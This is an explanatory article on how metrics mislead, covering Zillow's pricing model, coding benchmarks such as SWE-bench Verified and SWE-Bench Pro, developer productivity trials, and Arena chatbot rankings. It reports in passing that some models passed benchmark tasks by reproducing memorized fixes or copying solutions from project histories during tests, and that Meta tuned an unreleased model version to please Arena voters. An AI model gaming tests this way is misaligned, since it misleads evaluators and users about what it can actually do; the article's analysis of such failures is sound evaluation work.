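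These are allegations, and the court was deciding only whether the investors could sue as a group. *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (Real Estate News, 2026) reports Zillow's defence that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models, not high accuracy, and that press and analyst reports had already covered its forecasting difficulties seven times. A trial might have established what happened, but Zillow agreed in October 2026 to settle the case for $212.5 million (Bishop, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, 2026). The court must still approve the settlement.

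The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. According to the investors' complaint, posted by the law firm Kessler Topaz, managers overrode the model because they thought it was pricing houses too low for the current market and causing Zillow to miss its purchase targets. If they were right, the model had failed to keep up with rising prices, which fits Zillow's admission that its forecasts were wrong in both directions. The managers then raised offers by hand shortly before price growth slowed. The model was inaccurate, but the managers chose to buy so many houses at higher prices.

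Opendoor and Offerpad faced the same market and kept buying houses after Zillow stopped, so the slowdown did not force every such firm to close. That doesn't prove their estimates were better, since they may have bought more cautiously or had owners willing to bear larger losses. Zillow also had a profitable advertising business to protect. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company's explanation at the time that consistent profits would require a scale that tied up too much capital and made its earnings too volatile. A company with no other business might have carried on with the same forecasts.

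### Predictions that change what they predict

Even when Zillow only displayed its estimates, they could influence the prices they were meant to predict. An owner who sees a Zestimate of $400,000 may ask for about that much, and a buyer who has seen it too may find the price reasonable. The house then sells for close to $400,000 partly because of the estimate, so the measured error is smaller than it would have been if nobody had seen the estimate.

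Once Zillow offered to pay the estimated price, owners could profit when the estimate was too high, and they had no reason to correct it. An accuracy figure measured while nobody acts on the predictions may not hold once people respond to them. The response can come from the provider, as when Google changed its search engine, or from developers who adapt their systems to a public ranking.

Tests on archived data can't reveal this kind of failure, however carefully the testers avoid leakage. Records of past sales show what houses sold for, but not which owners would have accepted an offer from Zillow. To find out, a firm has to make real offers to a limited number of owners and measure its profit on the houses it buys, after repairs and selling costs. The pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas could have served as such a test, although Fortune noted in 2022 that Zillow had not shared details of the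 results. The pilots could not have shown what would happen in the 2021 market, or after managers began raising the offers.

In the annual report that recorded the $881 million loss, Zillow also said that an upgrade had made the Zestimate more accurate. It still publishes the Zestimate's median error, and later listed it as 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for others.

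## Coding benchmarks and working software

Zillow published an error figure that did not measure what its business needed. Companies that buy AI coding tools face a similar problem, because a model can score well on a coding benchmark without helping anyone finish useful software. The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified (SWE stands for software engineering). After 2024, announcements of new AI models routinely included its scores. Researchers have since measured several of the steps between scoring well on it and producing software that people use.

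### How SWE-bench Verified works

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which also records every change. An issue is a bug report or a request for a new feature. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

Each task in the benchmark starts from an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A computer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set already passes on the old code and checks whether the patch has broken anything. The model solves the task only if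 its patch passes every test.

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench (2023) were unfair. For example, an issue might allow several interpretations while the tests accepted only one. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents these 500 as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software issues. OpenAI also used such tests to judge how much its models could do without human help, which it treated as a safety question.

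Scores on the benchmark rose quickly. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, used a sample of 95 of its tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, solved 30 of them, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, solved 63. On the whole benchmark, the best models of early 2025 solved 40% to 52% of tasks. The record then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score. These figures come from different testing set-ups, so the differences between them are approximate.

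### What OpenAI's audit found

Because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

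Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, three points above the record. The number of faulty tasks may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one task, users wanted a diagram-drawing tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem could fail because its function had another name. In other tasks, the tests checked for more than the issue asked. For example, the programmers of one mathematics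 library had fixed three issues in a single pull request, and the benchmark tested for all three fixes although it had described only one of the issues to the model.

Faulty tests of this kind make scores too low, while contamination makes them too high. AI companies train their models on public code, and the issues, fixes and tests in this benchmark are all public. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6% of the benchmark) that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web toolkit, had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

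OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models had memorized at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix from a fragment of one issue, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced both the issue and the fix from only the task's identifying number.

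The audit does not show how much of each model's score came from memorization. But the two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. So among the top scores, a higher one could mean that the model had seen more of the answers. OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting the score too, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

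### The replacement and the current leaders

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI created this harder benchmark, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, which can open files and run tests by themselves, investigated each task, and a researcher then made the final judgment. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

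If that is right, the score of 80.3% was a warning sign. A model that solved every sound task would reach only 70%, so to score 80.3% it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some of those were too easy to pass. Human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark accepted incomplete repairs. Models could also cheat by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this. Cleaner training data would not have prevented this leakage, because it happened during the test.

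One way to avoid both kinds of leakage is to use code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from companies' private code. In September 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks. Although eight systems tried each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs, repeated attempts at one task are weak evidence of how a system would do on others. The standard error of the 38.8% score could be as large as √(0.388 × 0.612 / 10), or 15 percentage points.

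Other recent comparisons also favour Anthropic's models for programming. Epoch AI combines several benchmarks into a software engineering index, which uses its own scale rather than percentages. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 164. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven professional fields but called it bad at software engineering. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

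### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

Even perfect tests would check only what a patch does, but maintainers also care whether they will be able to read and change the code later. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI patches as they would ordinary pull requests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

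Maintainers can disagree about good code too, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as a yardstick:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with a mergeable AI patch / 0.68

For example, a model that produced mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after adjusting for their inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

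Some of the rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's style. Others broke other code or failed to solve the issue, even though they had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and most of that improvement would not show up in a score based only on tests.

METR does not conclude that these models were incapable of mergeable work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after getting comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier for the models than a real one.

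It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. The adjusted merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### The 2025 slowdown

A mergeable patch does not help a developer if getting it from a model takes longer than writing it would have. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR to measure how access to AI affected the time developers took. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used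 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found S = 19%, so work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

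The best models of the time could already solve up to half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Predicting from those scores that AI would make good programmers much faster would have been wrong for these sixteen programmers, and asking them would not have corrected the mistake.

Earlier trials of a simpler tool had the opposite result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total. It finds that the original GitHub Copilot of about 2022, which suggested code as the developer typed, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points. Less experienced developers gained the most. Becker and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen developers who knew their projects extremely well. Those projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers had little to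 learn from a model, and much of the code was unfamiliar to it. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

The researchers warned readers not to assume that AI was useless elsewhere. They also saw a real possibility that later models would speed up the same developers, because AI was improving so fast.

### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These tools can edit many files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks:

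| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates understate the time saved, because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed out of the trial or withheld tasks from it. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours otherwise.

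A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks, the trial covers the remaining 70 and finds a saving of only 7%. Zillow had a similar problem because homeowners, who had information about their houses that its model lacked, decided which offers to accept.

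METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they worked on something else while an agent was running. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

The size of the resulting error is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% with deliberately generous assumptions about AI's effect on the missing tasks and developers. METR thinks developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

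### A company that doubled its pull requests

By then, few developers wanted to work without AI, so researchers turned to records of what developers did with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed studies. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

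The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than twice as many. The developers mainly used Cursor at first and Claude Code later. During the study, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

AI may not have caused the whole increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while the coworkers go from 20 to 22. The new user's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the coworkers' by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. The researchers' main estimate for April 2026 was a factor of 1.46.

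Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how heavily. Two stricter methods estimated average gains after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods are too strict, because both methods attribute most of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the passage of time.

People given a numerical target can also be tempted to improve the number instead of the work. Developers could have split their changes into smaller pull requests to raise their count, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure how useful the added code was.

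The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly. It would probably have risen if the extra code had been full of mistakes, so this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests. Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to change, would not show up in reverts.

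The company was an unusually favourable place for AI because it set no limits on use. The extra output had a cost, as monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This is consistent with the 2025 trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

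Even so, the 2025 slowdown result was out of date within about a year. The trial was a sound measurement of how sixteen experts worked with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. By early 2026, developers had much better models and agents, and METR's own evidence, though weak, had moved in the same direction as the company's. SWE-bench Verified had led people to expect too much of early-2025 models, but its scores correctly showed that models were improving fast.

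### From code to software that people use

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, through to release, when developers publish a numbered version of a program. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

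The table shows how much output rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents complete a whole task alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, usually smaller than a pull request.

| Tool and year of adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
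|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, 2022 | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents, 2025 | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents, 2025 | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | no estimate |

The 2022 tool was the original GitHub Copilot. The 2025 agents included Claude Code and Codex, whose underlying models improved over the year, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Demirer and colleagues' headline figures, increases of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases, are sums of these effects. The commits figure covers all three kinds of tool, but the releases figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, so the gap is slightly smaller but still very large. The sums also combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed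 the full 30%.

Results also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, while the estimates for Codex and GitHub's interactive agent were close to zero. The margins of error for those two don't rule out a moderate gain. Claude Code users may have been more skilled to begin with.

People may also adopt a new tool just before a busy period. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than the 109% for interactive agents. Some of the measured effect of AI may therefore come from timing, but probably not most of it.

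The researchers explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. More code is of limited use if people have no more time to review it, combine it and prepare a release. In their model, if the supply of work from one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next stage grows by

G = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its supply rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily extra supply can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than 26%.

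This calculation makes the strong assumption that human effort at the later stage stays fixed. The company that He and colleagues studied partly avoided the bottleneck by automating much of its code review. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies move people and resources to the later stages, such as merging and releasing software.

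Better models might also ease the bottleneck. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the rise in commits was fairly stable until Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and then grew sharply. Demirer et al. conclude that better models, rather than practice, explain most of the growth. He et al. found that gains grew with accumulated use, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real release dates.

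Demirer and colleagues also checked whether anyone used the additional software. They tracked new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, until May 2026. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether these apps were poor or just not yet discovered, and their data did not cover software that companies build for their own use.

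## Chatbot rankings by public vote

Automated tests can show whether code works, but not whether a chatbot has given good career advice or written a good wedding speech. The best-known ranking of chatbots relies on public votes instead. It launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for its new model, but the version that earned the score was not the one Meta released.

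### How votes become a ranking

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models labelled A and B, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway the voter. There is also no answer key for a model to memorize, which was the problem with SWE-bench Verified.

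A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Arena puts them on a logarithmic scale, on which the same formula becomes

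P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where R is a model's published score. In the week of November 16–22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese news site. A difference of 45 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)), or about 56%. Leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the leader to the 29th model only 56 times out of 100. Over the second-placed model, seven points behind, the leader's expected share is 51%.

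### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave it an Arena score of 1417 but attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

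Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were longer than its rivals' and had more formatting and emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name.

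Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top of the ranking, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimizing too much for rankings of this kind had misled Meta, because it had not produced the assistant that people used most.

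Arena has a correction for presentation, called style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation. If voters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of which model wrote them, the calculation attributes that part of a model's wins to length. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so the tuning must have changed more than length and formatting. It may have made the answers friendlier, or better for the kind of question that Arena's visitors ask.

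### Private tests and the dispute about them

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. The study analysed 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

The researchers objected mainly to private testing. A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and make only the best public. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, all before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from universities.

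To show how much this practice could raise a score, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also simulated the practice, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margin of error. The last point is correct, but it doesn't rebut the complaint, because a company that can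 publish the higher of two scores and hide the lower one benefits from differences within that margin.

### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

The size of this gain is easy to estimate. Suppose a company enters N equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives each score an independent standard error s. On average, the highest score will exceed the true one by

gain = s · m(N)

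where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

For a model that wins about half its contests against opponents of known strength, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had received 4,262 votes, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% margin of about ±10, matching the margin Arena published. The table shows the average gain from luck alone.

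| Votes per version | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Arena was much closer to the truth about how many points luck can add. Its estimate of 11 points for 50 tests is close to the 14 in the table. For the best of ten equally good versions to gain 100 points by luck, each score would need a standard error of 65 points, which means about 30 votes per version.

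A small gain in points can move a model up many places in a crowded ranking. In November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth, so an extra 22 points would have lifted the tenth model to second. Users would hardly have noticed the difference, since a 22-point gain corresponds to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%.

This kind of luck disappears if Arena scores the chosen version only on new votes. If Arena also counts the old votes, the lucky gain shrinks slowly. A version that gained 13 points by luck over 3,000 votes would still be about 6 points too high after another 3,000.

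In practice, the versions a company tests are not equally good. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation τ, the winner's average lead over a typical version splits into two parts:

real part = m(N) · τ² / √(s² + τ²)

lucky part = m(N) · s² / √(s² + τ²)

With 27 versions, a standard error of 11 and a τ of 15, the winner would appear about 37 points better than the average version. About 24 of those points would be real, and the other 13 would be luck that disappears with new votes. Arena considers the real gain a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

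However, "real" here means only that Arena's voters would keep preferring that version. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If a 38-point difference spanned only nine models, a 22-point gain from luck can't explain most of a 30-place gap like Maverick's. Tuning to voters' taste is a much better explanation, and Zuckerberg more or less confirmed it. Google's engineers chose 45 queries from 50 million candidates, while Meta chose from 27 versions, so chance could affect Meta's result far less. But Meta could also shape its candidates to please the voters.

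### Who gets the voters' prompts

Companies also learn from the contests, because they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

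Arena objected that the researchers had undercounted open models, which by its own figures made up 40.9% of the total. Singh and colleagues' figure is close to Arena's, at 38.6%, if fully open-source models are counted along with open-weight ones. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and the biggest companies tend to have several of them. This is sensible for a website, but it gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

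The data are useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible advantage, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. They then tested each copy on 500 difficult Arena prompts, and another AI model chose between the copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

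| Share of training data from Arena | Contests won | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The copies had learned to do better on Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

Arena replied that a test with an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts is not the same as its live vote. The researchers had chosen this test because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps on similar prompts, but weaker evidence about how many places a model would gain in the public ranking.

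Arena's retirement of older models caused another problem. The Bradley-Terry method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if they have faced common opponents under similar conditions. But the mix of prompts changed. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that stops competing keeps a score based on the old mix, even if it would do much better or worse on the new one. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's official list of retired models had only 47.

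### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. Since September 2025, if a model was tested privately, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also publishes a list of all retired models. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two turn out to differ.

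Arena did not adopt the proposals that would have ended selective reporting. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Companies can still test as many versions as Arena has room for, and Arena still sends the results only to them. New votes should remove most of the luck from the winner's score, but they can't remove the effect of tuning a model to voters' taste.

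Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many smaller repairs. In September 2025, Arena began discarding votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. In May 2026, it added votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. It found and corrected for two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat.

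Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. In the November ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503 ± 9 points. Only two models were clearly better, so it could have been as high as third. It could also have been tenth or lower.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026. Every major AI company uses the ranking, so Arena may have to enforce its rules against its own customers.

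### Why millions of votes do not cure a biased sample

More votes reduce the margin of error, but they don't correct the bias that arises when voters differ from the people whose preferences matter. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. Compared with the CDC's count of people who had received a vaccine, the survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A poll of only about 1,000 people, designed more carefully to be representative, came much closer.

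Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician and one of the study's authors, had earlier published an identity that explains such errors:

sample average − true average = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero.

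Suppose that 60% of 255 million adults have had a vaccine, and that vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond to a survey. For every 100 adults, the 60 vaccinated ones count double, so the survey result would be 120 / (120 + 40), or 75%. With 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32 and σ is 0.49, so an error of 15 points requires a ρ of just under 0.01. That correlation, which most people would dismiss as too small to matter, makes the survey only about as accurate as a random sample of 11 people would typically be. With ten times as many responses, the result would still be 75% if vaccinated people were still twice as likely to respond.

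A larger survey was also less accurate in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys with the official vaccination records. The survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while the one with 2,700 had an average error of 14%.

Arena's voters also select themselves and choose their own questions. Singh and colleagues think software developers are overrepresented among them. In a set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena cut off prompts at 12,000 characters, which excluded many long documents.

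Suppose developers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers B 60% of the time. If 70% of voters are developers, A wins 54% of the votes and leads by 28 Elo points. If only 20% of chatbot users are developers, A would win 44% of the votes among users and trail by 42 Elo points. With the same 70% share of developers, a million votes would measure the 54% very precisely but still rank A first, although users overall prefer B. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a single ranking assumes everyone has the same preferences. Even a perfectly representative vote would rank B first for developers, even though they usually prefer A.

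The comparison with the vaccine surveys has limits, though. Each Arena voter compares two answers to the same question, so voters' traits cause a bias only if they affect the choice between the models. Being unusually strict or generous doesn't matter if voters treat both models alike. The vaccine surveys also had a clear target, the adult population, and an official count that revealed their error. Nobody has a list of all the conversations people have with chatbots, or a record of which model would have served them better, so the size of Arena's bias is unknown. It may be small for someone who asks the same sort of questions as Arena's visitors.

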